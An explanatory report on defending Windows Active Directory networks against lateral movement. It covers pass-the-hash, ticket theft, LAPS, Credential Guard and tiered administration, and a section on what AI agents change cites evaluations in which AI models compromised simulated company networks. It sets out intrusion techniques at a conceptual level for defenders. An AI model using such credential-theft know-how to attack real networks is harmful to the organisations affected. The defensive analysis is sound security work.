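# Enterprise hardening against lateral movement, and whether it stops AI agents

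## How intruders spread through a company network, and what hardening changes

Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first compromised machine to others in the same organisation. That first machine, the foothold, is usually an ordinary employee's laptop, and few intruders want it for its own sake. The payroll records, the backups and the servers that control all the accounts are elsewhere. Hardening a network against lateral movement means changing its configuration, accounts and layout so that fewer routes lead from a foothold to something valuable. The practice assumes that some machines will be compromised. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), a study at Microsoft, says that defenders must expect to lose a small fraction of their machines to software flaws, deceived employees or insiders.

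### Active Directory, hashes and tickets

Most company networks keep their accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service, which controls who may log on where. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes it as the most widely used system of its kind. The directory is a database of objects such as users, computers and groups. Microsoft's *Define AD DS* defines a domain as a container for these objects, a forest as one or more domains with a common root, and a domain controller as a server that holds a copy of the database. When an employee logs on, the domain controller checks the identity of both the computer and the person. It then helps determine which files and resources that person may use, according to Microsoft's *Active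 Directory Structure and Storage Technologies*.

Whoever controls a domain controller therefore controls every account in the domain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that such an intruder can read email and open file servers, and can often extend that access to the company's cloud services. Removing a determined intruder may require resetting every password or rebuilding the directory. The agencies add that the directory's design gives every ordinary user enough permission to find and exploit its weaknesses, and intruders sometimes come to know a company's directory better than the company does.

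When someone types a password, Windows converts it into a scrambled form, called a hash, and holds the hash in memory, as Microsoft's *Passwords technical overview* describes. For a local account, which exists on one machine and opens only that machine, Windows compares the hash with a copy stored there. For a domain account, Windows uses the hash to prove the user's identity to the domain controller. Because Windows relies on the hash in both cases, a thief who has it can often use it in place of the password.

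The other secret is the ticket, a time-limited proof of identity. Kerberos, the main Windows logon protocol, uses two kinds. After a successful logon, the domain controller issues a ticket-granting ticket, which lets the computer act on the user's behalf. When the user opens a shared folder, the computer presents that ticket to the domain controller and receives a service ticket, valid only for the server that holds the folder. An intruder who steals a ticket-granting ticket can reach everything the user can until the ticket expires, whereas a stolen service ticket gives access to only one service.

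Windows keeps these secrets in memory by design, so that people don't have to type a password for each folder and mailbox. Microsoft's *Credentials processes in Windows authentication* lists many ordinary actions that leave them there, such as logging on at the keyboard or by remote desktop, running a service or a scheduled task, and using a remote administration tool. The secrets belong to the logon session and remain available while it stays open.

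### One intrusion, step by step

At a hypothetical furniture maker with 600 employees, a clerk in accounts opens an attachment in a phishing email, which lets an intruder run programs on the clerk's laptop. The company lets employees administer their own laptops, so the intruder has administrator powers on this one and can read what Windows holds in memory and on disk.

The intruder's first useful find on the clerk's laptop is the built-in local administrator account. The IT department set up every laptop from one template with the same password, so the password hash from the clerk's machine gives the intruder access to all the others. The laptops don't need this access to one another, and giving each one a unique random password removes it.

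The laptop's memory also holds a support technician's hash and ticket, which are more useful to the intruder. The technician logged on by remote desktop that morning to repair a printer connection and left the session open. The intruder is abusing the authority that any computer receives from the people who log on to it. Windows can keep such secrets in protected memory that even the machine's administrator can't reach, but according to Microsoft's *How Credential Guard works*, this protection covers the ticket-granting ticket and not service tickets.

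The technician belongs to a group that administers the company's file server. The technician got this access two years ago to help with a migration, and nobody revoked it afterwards. The intruder uses the technician's identity to take over the server. The company could have prevented this by removing that access, since people who repair laptops seldom need to administer servers. It could also have divided the network (segmentation) so that a laptop can fetch files from the server but cannot open an administrator's connection to it.

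A domain administrator logs on to the file server to look into a failed backup. The intruder, who has been waiting for such a logon, uses the administrator's ticket to get into the domain controller. The logon exposed the credentials of the company's most powerful account on a machine with much weaker protection than that account needs. Separate administrator accounts that work only from dedicated workstations and never log on to ordinary servers prevent this exposure. Security staff call the top layer of systems and accounts Tier 0, and the first rule in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is that Tier 0 accounts do not expose their credentials to anything in a lower tier.

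Even if the administrator had never used the file server, the intruder could have tried other routes. Any user may ask the domain controller for a Kerberos ticket to a service. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with the hash of the service account's password, so an intruder can use the ticket to guess a weak password. A badly configured certificate service may also issue the intruder a certificate in someone else's name. Stricter Kerberos and certificate settings address these two weaknesses. If the company links its directory to a cloud service, an intruder who takes over one may also reach the other. Requiring separate accounts for cloud administrators keeps a compromise from spreading between the directory and the cloud service.

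### Attack paths

The chain from the clerk's laptop to the domain controller is an attack path. The usual way to study such paths is to draw the network as a graph whose points are machines, accounts and groups. An arrow runs from one point to another wherever control of the first gives control of the second. For example, arrows run from the laptop to the account of the technician who logs on to it, from that account to the group, and from the group to the file server. An intruder who controls one point can follow the arrows to reach every point downstream.

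Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, which John Lambert wrote in 2015, describes the mistake of listing a company's machines and protecting each according to its importance. If Bob administers the domain controller from a workstation, the domain controller is only as safe as that workstation and every machine on which the workstation's other administrators log on. The graph shows these dependencies as arrows, and on this view hardening means removing them.

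Dunagan and colleagues measured how much deletion could achieve in one large organisation. They mapped 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, along with the logons from eight and a half days in March 2007, and picked 1,000 machines at random as hypothetical starting points for an intruder. Of these, 981 would have let the intruder take over more than 1,000 other machines. Their software, Heat-ray, then searched for the arrows whose removal would cut off the most machines, and the researchers accepted a proposed change only if they judged that employees could still do their work. One round of changes reduced the 981 to 453, and ten rounds reduced it to 41.

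The review took less than three hours and approved 1,745 changes, which addressed a few ordinary problems. Some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members. Automated scripts used powerful accounts to log on to large numbers of machines, and administrators with wide powers logged on where they didn't need to.

Simpler rules did much worse on the same map. When the researchers only confined powerful accounts to a single machine each, about 776 of the 1,000 footholds still led to more than 1,000 machines. Adding a second rule, which removed administrator rights from the groups with the widest reach, reduced that number to about 240. A company can therefore apply a sound control thoroughly and gain little, because the remaining arrows lead to the same places.

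These results were calculated from a map of the network, and nobody attacked the hardened network to check them. The map also left out software flaws, so a real intruder would have had more routes than it showed. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that the remaining 41 machines could be cut to zero, because people with important administrative duties have to log on somewhere. The map can also change after the defenders have finished. Lambert points out in an essay for Microsoft that a vulnerable machine lets an attacker create new arrows.

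The first internet worm, in 1988, used identities from one machine to enter the next, yet in 2009 Dunagan and colleagues knew of no such attack inside a large enterprise. SpecterOps, which sells software for mapping attack paths, later described this chaining of identities in The CyberWire's *From Access to Attack Paths* as what intruders almost always do next. Finding the path has also become easy. In 2016 three security researchers released BloodHound, a free program that draws the graph of a company's directory and is used by both attackers and defenders. One of the three, Robbins, says in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that it discovers in seconds what used to take days or weeks by hand.

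### Barriers, friction and detection

A barrier is a control that removes a route, however much effort the intruder spends. For example, if the domain administrator's account cannot log on to the file server, the server never holds the administrator's ticket, so an intruder cannot get it there. Friction is a control that leaves the route open but makes it slower, more expensive or more tedious to use. A longer password on a service account is friction because an intruder can still guess it in principle.

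The line between friction and a barrier can be a matter of degree. Windows can give a service account a 120-character password and change it automatically. Guessing a password that long is so hard that the friction is, for practical purposes, a barrier. A barrier closes one route but does not affect the others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the tiered model of administration makes many techniques "significantly more difficult" and some of them "impossible", but they do not say what share of techniques falls into each group.

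Barriers and friction are both forms of prevention. Detection and response are for intruders who get some way into the network anyway, and the aim is to notice and expel them before the damage is done. The main tool is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that watches for signs of attack and can block a program or cut the machine off from the network. When SpecterOps (2025) surveyed 518 cybersecurity decision-makers, EDR was the tool that most of them used against attack paths. SpecterOps added that EDR has gaps in this role. The company has its own product to sell, but the point is sound, because EDR may catch an intruder who uses the technician's forgotten right to the file server, but it doesn't remove that right, so the next intruder can try to use it too.

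An intruder with a stolen ticket is hard to detect because they look much like the ticket's owner. Many attacks on Active Directory use legitimate functions and produce the same log entries as normal work, according to the agencies' guidance quoted by SecurityWeek. One remedy is to plant decoy objects in the directory that nobody has an honest reason to touch, so any use of them reveals an intruder.

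Prevention also helps detection. The agencies argue that an intruder who finds the easy routes shut must turn to more complex and riskier techniques, and is more likely to trip an alarm. This helps only if somebody is watching and acts in time. Otherwise, the added obstacles only delay the intruder.

### What an AI agent might change

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. A program called a harness gives the model a goal and a set of tools. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget. An agent's ability to attack a network depends on all these parts. For that reason, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works on cyber operations, treats the combination of model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy as the thing to measure.

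Such an attacker could differ from a human one in several ways, most obviously in patience. Many defenses that only slow intruders down work because people get bored. For example, one of 40,000 old documents on a file server may contain a password, and few human intruders will read them all, but an agent can. It can also work in parallel, with one copy working on the certificate service while another reads the documents.

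Another difference is cost. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model's quickest successful run against a simulated company network took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, a price at which an attacker can afford many failures. However, a set-up error had given the model a head start, and no security team was watching.

It is harder to predict how noticeable an agent would be. Several copies of it probing the network at once should leave more traces than one careful person would, but an agent can also easily wait a day between steps, which can make its activity harder to spot.

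An AI agent that only found routes through a network quickly would add little to what BloodHound has offered since 2016. Agents that can create new routes would matter more. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could turn software vulnerabilities into working building blocks for an attack and join them into complete chains. A company that has removed every route on its map could still be exposed to routes that such an agent creates.

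There is already some evidence that better security is not enough to stop AI agents. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that two models with their cyber safeguards off broke through a simulated network, while an older model failed every time. The network had stronger controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted route. Perhaps it still had a few paths that more thorough hardening would have removed. Or perhaps any network in which people can do their jobs has some path that a capable enough agent will find, and hardening only makes the search longer.

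## Random local administrator passwords and protection of credentials in memory

The intruder at the furniture maker stole two kinds of credentials from the clerk's laptop. The hash of a shared local administrator password gave access to all the other laptops, and a support technician's hash and ticket, taken from memory, gave access to the file server. If each laptop had had its own random password, the stolen local hash would have been useless on the others. Protecting credentials in memory would have made the technician's hash and ticket much harder to copy. Windows includes both controls, and a company needs both because the memory protection doesn't cover local accounts.

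### Pass-the-hash

Pass-the-hash is the use of a stolen hash to log on to other machines. In a Microsoft white paper, *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash (PtH) Attacks and Other Credential Theft Techniques*, Jungles, Margosis and colleagues (2012) explain why it works. The attack depends on NTLM, an older Windows logon protocol still used alongside Kerberos. The server sends the client a challenge, and the client uses the hash to calculate a response. A correct response proves only that the client holds the hash, so a thief who has the hash can log on without knowing the password.

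Hashing normally protects people whose password records leak, because a thief must still guess the password behind each hash, and a long password makes that impractical. A long password doesn't help against pass-the-hash, because the thief logs in with the hash itself. The hash works until the owner changes the password. A stolen ticket-granting ticket lasts about ten hours by default, or seven days with renewals.

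Windows also computes this hash without a salt, a random value that many systems mix into each password before hashing it so that two machines with the same password store different hashes. If an IT department copies one template onto 1,000 laptops, all of them hold the same hash for the local administrator.

According to Jungles and colleagues, an intruder can reuse a hash on another machine only if the intruder can reach that machine over the network, the account and hash are valid there, and the account has the right to log on over the network. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack. A firewall on each workstation can refuse connections from other workstations, a policy can forbid local accounts to log on over the network, which support staff seldom need them to do, or each machine can have a different local administrator password. Jungles and colleagues rated the firewall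 and the restrictions on local accounts equally effective ("excellent"), and judged that restricting local accounts took less effort.

The intruder also needs administrator rights on the first machine to read the hash. The furniture maker's clerk had these rights, but many employees could do without them. Jungles and colleagues also rated removing them "excellent", but expected it to take a lot of work, because some old programs don't run without them and support staff have to take over tasks that employees used to do themselves. Smart cards help less. After the card has established who someone is, Windows still uses an ordinary hash or ticket to prove that person's identity to each server, and an intruder can steal it from memory.

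Microsoft is now withdrawing NTLM, the protocol that accepts the hash. *Advancing Windows security* (mariam_gewida, 2026) announced that the next major release of Windows Server, and the associated desktop releases, will block NTLM over the network by default. Local accounts have helped to keep NTLM in use, because Kerberos normally relies on a domain controller, which has no record of them. Microsoft's solution is a small Kerberos service on each machine, which it planned to release in the second half of 2026. Companies will be able to turn NTLM back on, and those that depend on old software may well do so. Blocking NTLM also doesn't prevent the use of stolen Kerberos tickets, which is one reason Jungles and colleagues rated it "minimal" as a defence in 2012.

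### How LAPS works

US government red teams have found shared local administrator passwords inside large organisations, although Microsoft has offered a remedy for about a decade. The remedy, Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS), gives each machine its own random local administrator password and changes it regularly. Microsoft released the original version as a separate download in 2016 and built a new one into Windows with the updates of April 11, 2023. The new version is free and runs on supported editions of Windows 10, Windows 11, and Windows Server 2019 and later. Unlike the original, it can encrypt passwords, store them in Microsoft's cloud directory and keep a history of old ones. Recent releases of Windows block installation of the original.

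The IT department first sets a policy for how long and complex the passwords must be and how often they change. According to Microsoft's *Key concepts in Windows LAPS*, each machine then generates its own random password and stores it in the directory, on the object that represents the machine, together with an expiry time. Once an hour, a background task on the machine checks whether the password has expired. If it has, the machine generates and stores a new one in its place.

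When technicians need to repair a machine, they look up its password in the directory. Permissions on the machine's object determine who may read it. A company can also have each machine encrypt its password before sending it, so that only one named user or group can decrypt it. By default, that group is Domain Admins, whose members control the whole domain. After a technician uses the password, LAPS can change it at the end of a grace period, so that a copy left in the technician's notes stops working.

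According to Microsoft's *Get started with Windows LAPS and Windows Server Active Directory*, a domain that runs below the 2016 functional level can store local administrator passwords only in clear text. Read permissions are then their only protection.

### What LAPS removes, and how a support group can restore it

Suppose a company's 1,000 machines share one local administrator password. An intruder who reads its hash on one machine can log on as administrator to all 1,000. On a graph of attack paths, an arrow runs from each machine to each of the 999 others, for a total of 999,000 arrows. LAPS removes all of them. The intruder can still read the local hash on the first machine, but it works only there, where the intruder is already an administrator.

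Now suppose that the company lets its 20 support staff read every password. An intruder who takes over any one of their accounts can look up all 1,000 passwords, which gives the same access as a shared password would. The graph has far fewer arrows, because only 20 accounts lead to all the machines. But an intruder is likely to come across one of these accounts early, since support staff log on to the machines that need repair. The clerk's laptop at the furniture maker held a technician's ticket. If that technician could read every LAPS password, the intruder could use the ticket to look up the password for every laptop in the company.

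Microsoft considers it safest to let only Domain Admins read or decrypt the passwords. But every repair that needs a local password would then involve a domain administrator, which would make it hard to run a help desk. Microsoft therefore also suggests setting permissions according to the machine. The help desk might read the passwords of frontline workers' computers, for example, but not those of executives' laptops. A company with 1,000 machines could also divide them evenly among ten support groups, so that one stolen support account would give access to 100 machines. Permission to change a password's expiry time is much less dangerous, because an intruder with it can only make machines change their passwords more often.

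LAPS also has smaller gaps. It manages the account named in the policy, so a second administrator account in the template, perhaps for the software that set up the laptops, keeps the same password on every machine. Microsoft advises deleting such accounts after installation. LAPS also doesn't work while a machine is in safe mode. If somebody restores a machine from an old snapshot, its password may no longer match the one in the directory. Windows 11 24H2 and Windows Server 2025 can detect the mismatch and set a new password.

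LAPS stops attackers from reusing local password hashes across machines, because one machine's random password isn't valid on another. It blocks only this route, though, and a carelessly granted permission to read the passwords opens another to the same machines. Before a company concludes that LAPS has solved the problem, it should find out how many accounts can read the passwords and which machines the owners of those accounts log on to.

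### What Windows keeps in memory

The technician's account belongs to the domain, so LAPS has no effect on it. Its secrets are in the memory of LSASS (Local Security Authority Subsystem Service), the Windows process that checks logons and enforces the machine's security policy. In 2012, the secrets LSASS kept for each logon session included the hash, the Kerberos tickets and a reversibly encrypted copy of the password itself. Jungles and colleagues noted that companies could not stop the Windows versions of the time from storing that copy.

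Some ways of administering a machine leave no reusable secret on it. For instance, when an administrator opens a machine's event log from another computer, the machine normally receives only proof of the administrator's identity. An ordinary remote-desktop session does leave secrets, but Windows offers a safer mode. Microsoft's *Remote Credential Guard* describes how this mode redirects Kerberos requests to the technician's own computer, so the technician's credentials never reach the machine under repair. With this mode, the intruder at the furniture maker would have found no hash or ticket to copy, but might still have been able to send requests through the session while it was open.

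Restarting a machine clears the credentials that old sessions have left in memory. This helps only if the intruder has not reached the machine yet, because an intruder already on it can take new credentials as soon as somebody logs on.

For years, anyone with administrator rights on a machine could easily read these secrets, and the best-known program for doing so, Mimikatz, is freely available. Jungles and colleagues argued in 2012 that no single update could stop this, because Windows must be able to retrieve the secrets to use them, and an administrator can do whatever Windows can do. If Microsoft hid the secrets somewhere else or encrypted them differently, attackers would only have to update their tools. Microsoft has since tried blocking other programs from reading LSASS's memory and, later, moving the secrets to a place that Windows itself cannot read.

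### LSASS as a protected process

In Windows 8.1 and later, LSASS can run as a protected process, which stops ordinary programs from reading its memory or inserting code into it, even if an administrator runs them. A protected LSASS also loads only plug-ins signed by Microsoft, so an intruder cannot easily use a fake smart-card driver to run code inside it. Microsoft turns this protection on by default in new installations of Windows 11 22H2 or later, if the machine belongs to an organisation's directory and has suitable hardware. Machines upgraded from an earlier release don't get it automatically.

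The main drawback is that unsigned plug-ins stop working. These can include smart-card drivers and the filters some companies use to reject weak passwords. Windows has an audit mode that lists the plug-ins that would fail, so a company can replace them before it turns the protection on.

A protected LSASS still keeps its secrets within Windows. Windows also enforces the protection, so an intruder who gains control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, can remove that protection. According to SpecterOps' *Catching Credential Guard Off Guard* (2025), researchers have also shown ways around it that do not involve the kernel. An administrator may also be able to turn it off by changing a setting and waiting for a restart. A company can prevent this by locking the setting in the machine's firmware, but Microsoft leaves it unlocked by default.

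Running LSASS as a protected process therefore only slows an intruder down. It is still worth doing, because EDR software monitors LSASS closely, and SpecterOps describes access to its memory as "extremely noisy". Defeating the protection takes additional steps, and each gives the software another chance to raise an alarm.

### How Credential Guard isolates secrets

Credential Guard, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 10 in 2015, keeps secrets in memory that Windows cannot read. When the machine starts, it loads a hypervisor, software that can run several systems on one machine and keep their memory separate. Windows runs in one part of the memory, and a much smaller system runs in another, where a process stores the hashes and ticket-granting tickets. LSASS holds only encrypted copies that it cannot decrypt. The key stays in the smaller system's memory and changes each time that system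 starts.

When an employee opens a shared folder, LSASS passes the request to the isolated process. That process decrypts the secret, performs the calculation that proves the employee's identity, and returns the result without putting the secret in memory that Windows can read.

This design gets around the 2012 argument. An administrator can still do whatever Windows can do, but Windows can no longer read the secrets. An intruder who controls the kernel would still need a way through the hypervisor to read the protected memory. Running LSASS as a protected process, by contrast, leaves the secrets where they were and restricts access to them. Microsoft recommends using both.

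*Credential Guard and Kerberos delegation* (Zdrnja, 2024) describes a red-team exercise that began with an ordinary employee's account on a workstation. Zdrnja, who led the exercise, tried to extract the employee's ticket-granting ticket, but every attempt failed. The team later found that the workstation had Credential Guard turned on, which blocks a Kerberos feature the technique relied on. This is one incident, but Zdrnja was an experienced attacker and had expected the technique to work.

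### What Credential Guard does not cover

Microsoft publishes a long list of what Credential Guard does not protect, including local accounts, whose hashes Windows stores in a database on the machine's disk. Credential Guard therefore does not make a shared local password less dangerous on a network without LAPS.

Credential Guard also does not protect the directory database on a domain controller, which holds the hashes of every account in the domain. Microsoft advises against enabling Credential Guard on domain controllers because it adds no security there and may stop some programs from working. An intruder who has reached a domain controller has little need to search its memory for a single administrator's ticket.

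Credential Guard also can't stop a keylogger from capturing a password as it is typed. A password typed into an NTLM logon prompt is also readable in LSASS's memory. Saved website passwords remain exposed because the programs that use them need the passwords themselves.

The most important gap is that malware on a machine can use whatever access the logged-on person has, without copying any credentials. If the furniture maker had turned on Credential Guard, the intruder could not have stolen the technician's hash or ticket-granting ticket, but could still have used the technician's open session to connect to the file server.

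Credential Guard does make such access less convenient. The intruder has to work through the clerk's laptop, and only while the technician's session lasts, whereas a stolen hash works until the technician changes the password, from any machine that can reach the server. A human intruder who misses the session may have to watch the laptop for days until the technician returns. An AI agent can check for a new logon every few minutes with little effort, so the wait should hinder it less.

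### Where it is on, and what it breaks

Microsoft turns on Credential Guard by default in Windows 11 from version 22H2 and in Windows Server 2025. A desktop or laptop needs suitable hardware and an Enterprise or Education licence, so if the furniture maker had bought its laptops with Windows Pro, it normally couldn't use Credential Guard on them. For the default to apply to a server, the server must belong to a domain but not be a domain controller. If Credential Guard was explicitly turned off before an upgrade, it stays off afterwards.

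By default, administrators can also turn Credential Guard off remotely. This helps if something breaks, but an intruder with administrator rights can change the same setting, then wait for a restart and the next logon. A firmware lock prevents this because, according to Microsoft, someone has to press a key at the machine to remove it. Microsoft recommends turning Credential Guard on before a machine joins the domain or before any domain user logs on to it, because an intruder may already have stolen secrets that were in ordinary memory until then.

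Zdrnja wrote in December 2024 that many of the companies in these exercises still did not have Credential Guard turned on, and it was also off in the hardened network on which the AI Security Institute tested AI models. Compatibility is a likely reason. Microsoft's *Considerations and known issues when using Credential Guard* describes a number of things that stop working:

- Employees have to type their passwords in every new Windows session to use Wi-Fi or a VPN that relies on older password-based protocols.
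- Programs fail if they need older forms of Kerberos encryption or delegation, in which a server acts on a user's behalf.
- Saved passwords for remote desktop no longer work.
- Administrators may be unable to move running virtual machines from one Hyper-V server to another until they change how the servers prove their identity.

Companies can solve most of these problems by moving to newer protocols, such as Wi-Fi logon with certificates. Until then, they can only turn Credential Guard on or off for a whole machine, because it has no exceptions for individual programs or protocols. The extra password prompts also weaken security, because they train employees to type their passwords more often, and Credential Guard doesn't protect typed passwords.

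Leaving Credential Guard off has recently become a less attractive way to avoid the Wi-Fi problem. According to Microsoft's *Manage NTLMv1 changes and prevent network authentication issues in Windows* (2025), the updates of October 13, 2026 changed the default on recent versions of Windows, so that machines without Credential Guard also refuse to log on automatically with credentials derived from NTLMv1, the oldest form of NTLM. This affects many of the same Wi-Fi and VPN connections. Administrators can still allow these logons, but Microsoft wants this to be a temporary exception while they replace whatever depends on them.

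### Published attacks on Credential Guard

For most of its history, Credential Guard received little independent research. Before starting its own work, SpecterOps knew of only one publicly documented way to extract secrets from it, and that method was conspicuous and often impractical. In 2025, researchers published more serious weaknesses. NetSPI's *CVE-2025-21299 and CVE-2025-29809* describes two flaws that let an intruder extract a ticket-granting ticket that Credential Guard should have protected. Microsoft fixed them in January and April. In October, SpecterOps reported that an intruder could still misuse the isolated secrets on fully patched Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 machines.

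SpecterOps also confirmed that Credential Guard defeats the known tools, including Mimikatz. It therefore stops intruders who rely on those tools from copying hashes and ticket-granting tickets, but it mostly just slows attackers who can find new flaws or adapt fresh research. Few human intruders have had that skill, but Cheng and colleagues' results with Claude Mythos Preview suggest that AI models could make it much more common. LAPS is less vulnerable to such attackers because it protects against reused hashes by giving each machine a different local password, so an intruder who breaks into one machine's memory still finds only that machine's local password.

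Neither control can protect a powerful account whose owner logs on to a compromised machine and leaves the session open. Microsoft therefore recommends, in its advice on Credential Guard, dedicated computers for IT staff and others with access to valuable systems.

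## Separate accounts and workstations for administrators

The intruder at the furniture maker reached the domain controller because a domain administrator logged on to a file server that the intruder already controlled. LAPS and Credential Guard can't make such a logon safe, so Microsoft's remedy is to prevent it. Administrators get a separate account for each level of the network, and Windows blocks the more privileged accounts from logging on to less secure machines.

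### Three tiers

Microsoft's tier model sorts machines and accounts by how much of the network they control. In SpecterOps' *Establish security boundaries in your on-prem AD and Azure environment* (2022), Tier 0 contains everything with direct or indirect control over the directory, including the domain controllers. Tier 1 contains other servers and business applications, and Tier 2 contains workstations and other devices.

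Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* bars domain administrator accounts from logging on to ordinary servers or workstations, and server administrator accounts from logging on to workstations. Someone who administers the domain, servers and workstations therefore needs three administrator accounts, plus an ordinary one for email.

Lower tiers can still use the services of higher ones. For example, a laptop has to fetch its settings from a domain controller, and an accounts clerk opens documents on the file server. The rules forbid managing a higher tier from a lower one or leaving a higher tier's credentials on a lower tier's machine.

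Quest's *Implementing a tiered administration model in Active Directory*, by a Microsoft consultant, says the term "log on" causes the most confusion. Opening a shared folder counts as a logon, but it leaves no reusable credentials on the server. Running one program as a domain administrator on an ordinary laptop leaves reusable credentials there, even though the administrator never signed in at the Windows logon screen.

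With tiers in place, the furniture maker's administrator would have investigated the failed backup using a Tier 1 account. An intruder on the file server could have stolen that account's credentials and used them on other servers, but not on the domain controller. The intruder would also have had more trouble reaching the file server, because the support technician's account would have belonged to Tier 2 and had no rights on that server.

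### The odds of finding an administrator

Suppose that 1% of a large company's workstations hold a domain administrator's session, and that an intruder controls 50 workstations chosen at random. The chance that none of the 50 holds such a session is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the intruder has about a 39% chance of finding at least one. With 200 workstations, the chance rises to about 87%.

Asking administrators to be more careful only lengthens an intruder's search for an administrator session. If administrators cut the share of workstations with such a session to 0.1%, the intruder's chance of finding one on 50 workstations falls to about 5%, but on 500 workstations it is back up to about 39%. Strict tiering reduces the share to zero, so the intruder finds no session however many workstations they search.

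Without tiering, the company's real odds are probably worse than this calculation suggests. An intruder can stay on the 50 machines and wait for an administrator to log in, and an AI agent can watch all of them at once. An intruder can also break something so that an administrator logs in to fix it.

Support staff still log on to the workstations they repair, so tiering leaves some sessions there that an intruder could use. An intruder who captures a support account may be able to take over most of Tier 2.

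### How Windows enforces the rules

The older way to enforce the tiers is Group Policy, which distributes settings from the directory to the company's machines. The IT department uses it to configure every laptop and ordinary server to reject Tier 0 accounts. Each machine enforces this rule itself, so an intruder with administrator rights there can bypass it. If an administrator tries to log on to one of these machines by mistake, it rejects the account only after they have typed the password, which a keylogger may have recorded.

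Authentication policies move the decision to the domain controllers. Microsoft's *Authentication Policies and Authentication Policy Silos* explains the process:

1. The computer obtains its own Kerberos ticket from the domain controller.
2. When an administrator logs on, the computer uses that ticket to protect the request, a technique called Kerberos armoring. The domain controller can then tell which computer the request comes from.
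3. The domain controller checks whether the policy lets this account log on from this computer. If not, it refuses to issue a ticket-granting ticket, even if the password is correct.

A stolen Tier 0 password then does not work on the clerk's laptop, because the policy accepts it only from Tier 0 machines. Microsoft's *Protecting Tier 0 the Modern Way* adds that defenders can monitor the refused requests, so the policy also helps them detect misuse. A company can first run the policy in audit mode to see which logons it would block.

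Authentication policies have gaps. Kerberos armoring is off by default, and the policies can't restrict computer accounts. The domain's built-in Administrator account is always exempt. Microsoft advises companies to keep emergency accounts in case a badly configured policy locks out the normal administrators. Any account outside the policy needs strong protection, because if its password were stolen, it would work from any machine.

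Microsoft also recommends adding privileged users to the Protected Users group. According to Microsoft's *Protected Users security group*, members can't log on with NTLM, and Windows doesn't keep their passwords or hashes in memory after logon. Their ticket-granting tickets last four hours instead of the usual ten and can't be renewed. An intruder can still use a stolen ticket during those four hours, so the shorter lifetime makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

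Members of the Protected Users group can't log on to a laptop that isn't connected to the domain, and an old account may lack the newer encryption keys that the group requires. Microsoft warns companies to test the group before adding all their domain administrators, since they could lock themselves out. Service accounts must stay out of the group.

### Why administrators need separate computers

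A domain administrator may have a separate Tier 0 account but use it from the same laptop on which they read email. An intruder who controls that laptop can capture the password with a keylogger. The intruder can also wait until the administrator connects to a domain controller, then send commands through the open session. Multi-factor authentication does little to stop the second attack, because the administrator has already passed the check.

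Many companies make administrators connect through a jump server, a hardened machine between their laptops and the servers they manage. An intruder on the laptop can still follow the administrator through the jump server. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* makes the general point that the device on which a session starts limits how secure the whole session can be.

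A privileged access workstation is a locked-down computer used only for administration. *Secure Administrative Workstations* (Devore, 2016) recommends that it have no email or web browsing, run only approved programs and block incoming connections. Its owner shouldn't be its local administrator, because they might be tempted to undo restrictions that get in the way. The AI Security Institute's hardened test network also has a workstation for administration.

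Some companies try to avoid buying a second laptop by running a secure virtual machine on the ordinary one. Devore rejects this because a keylogger on the laptop can capture what the administrator types into the virtual machine. The reverse arrangement is acceptable. Microsoft's *Protecting high-risk environments with secure admin workstations* describes how the company's administrators use email and office programs in a virtual machine hosted on the secure workstation. Malware that infects the virtual machine still has to escape it to reach the workstation.

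Both judgments follow from what Microsoft calls the clean source principle, which requires anything that controls a system to be at least as trustworthy as that system. A laptop controls the virtual machines that run on it, so none of them can be safer than the laptop.

Even with dedicated workstations, an administrator in a hurry may log on from the nearest laptop unless the authentication policy restricts Tier 0 logons to those workstations and other Tier 0 machines.

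### From a separate forest to the enterprise access model

Microsoft once recommended moving the most powerful accounts into a separate Active Directory forest. The everyday forest trusted this administrative forest, often called the red forest, but not the other way round. An intruder who took over an ordinary server would find no administrators' accounts in the everyday forest to attack. Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests* presented the design as a simple improvement that needed little hardware and affected only IT staff.

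Microsoft has since withdrawn the general recommendation, and its *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* now warns that the design's technical complexity and operating costs add risk. The forest also protected only the local directory's administrators, while companies were moving much of their work to cloud services that had their own powerful administrators. Microsoft still accepts the design for some isolated networks, such as those in critical infrastructure, and sees no urgent need for other companies to dismantle a forest that works as intended. Microsoft runs a similar system itself because its cloud business requires extreme security.

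The replacement, the enterprise access model, covers cloud services as well as the local network. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* divides systems into three planes. The control plane replaces Tier 0 and determines who gets access to what. Tier 1 splits into a management plane, for the tools that configure and run systems across the company, and a data and workload plane, for business applications and their data. Tier 2 becomes a set of access pathways for employees, customers, programs and AI agents.

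An earlier Microsoft page, *Enterprise access model*, said the new model "supersedes and replaces" the tier model, so some companies may have concluded they no longer needed tiers. The consultant's article for Quest calls this a wrong impression. Most companies still rely on Active Directory for logons, and their cloud and local directories depend on each other so much that a company can't secure one without the other. *Cyber Attacks and Remediation*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, uses the three tiers in its guidance on expelling intruders.

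### Systems that belong in Tier 0 but aren't there

Any system or account that can manage a tier belongs to that tier, whether or not the company meant it to. Companies often make the mistake of putting the domain controllers in Tier 0 but leaving some of the systems that control them in Tier 1.

Most domain controllers now run as virtual machines. The people who administer the hypervisor can copy a domain controller's disk, which contains the password hash of every account in the domain. The backup system holds the same data. Monitoring and device-management tools often run software on the domain controllers, so whoever controls those tools may control the domain controllers too. A program that creates accounts for new employees may have permission to change every account in the domain, including those of the domain administrators.

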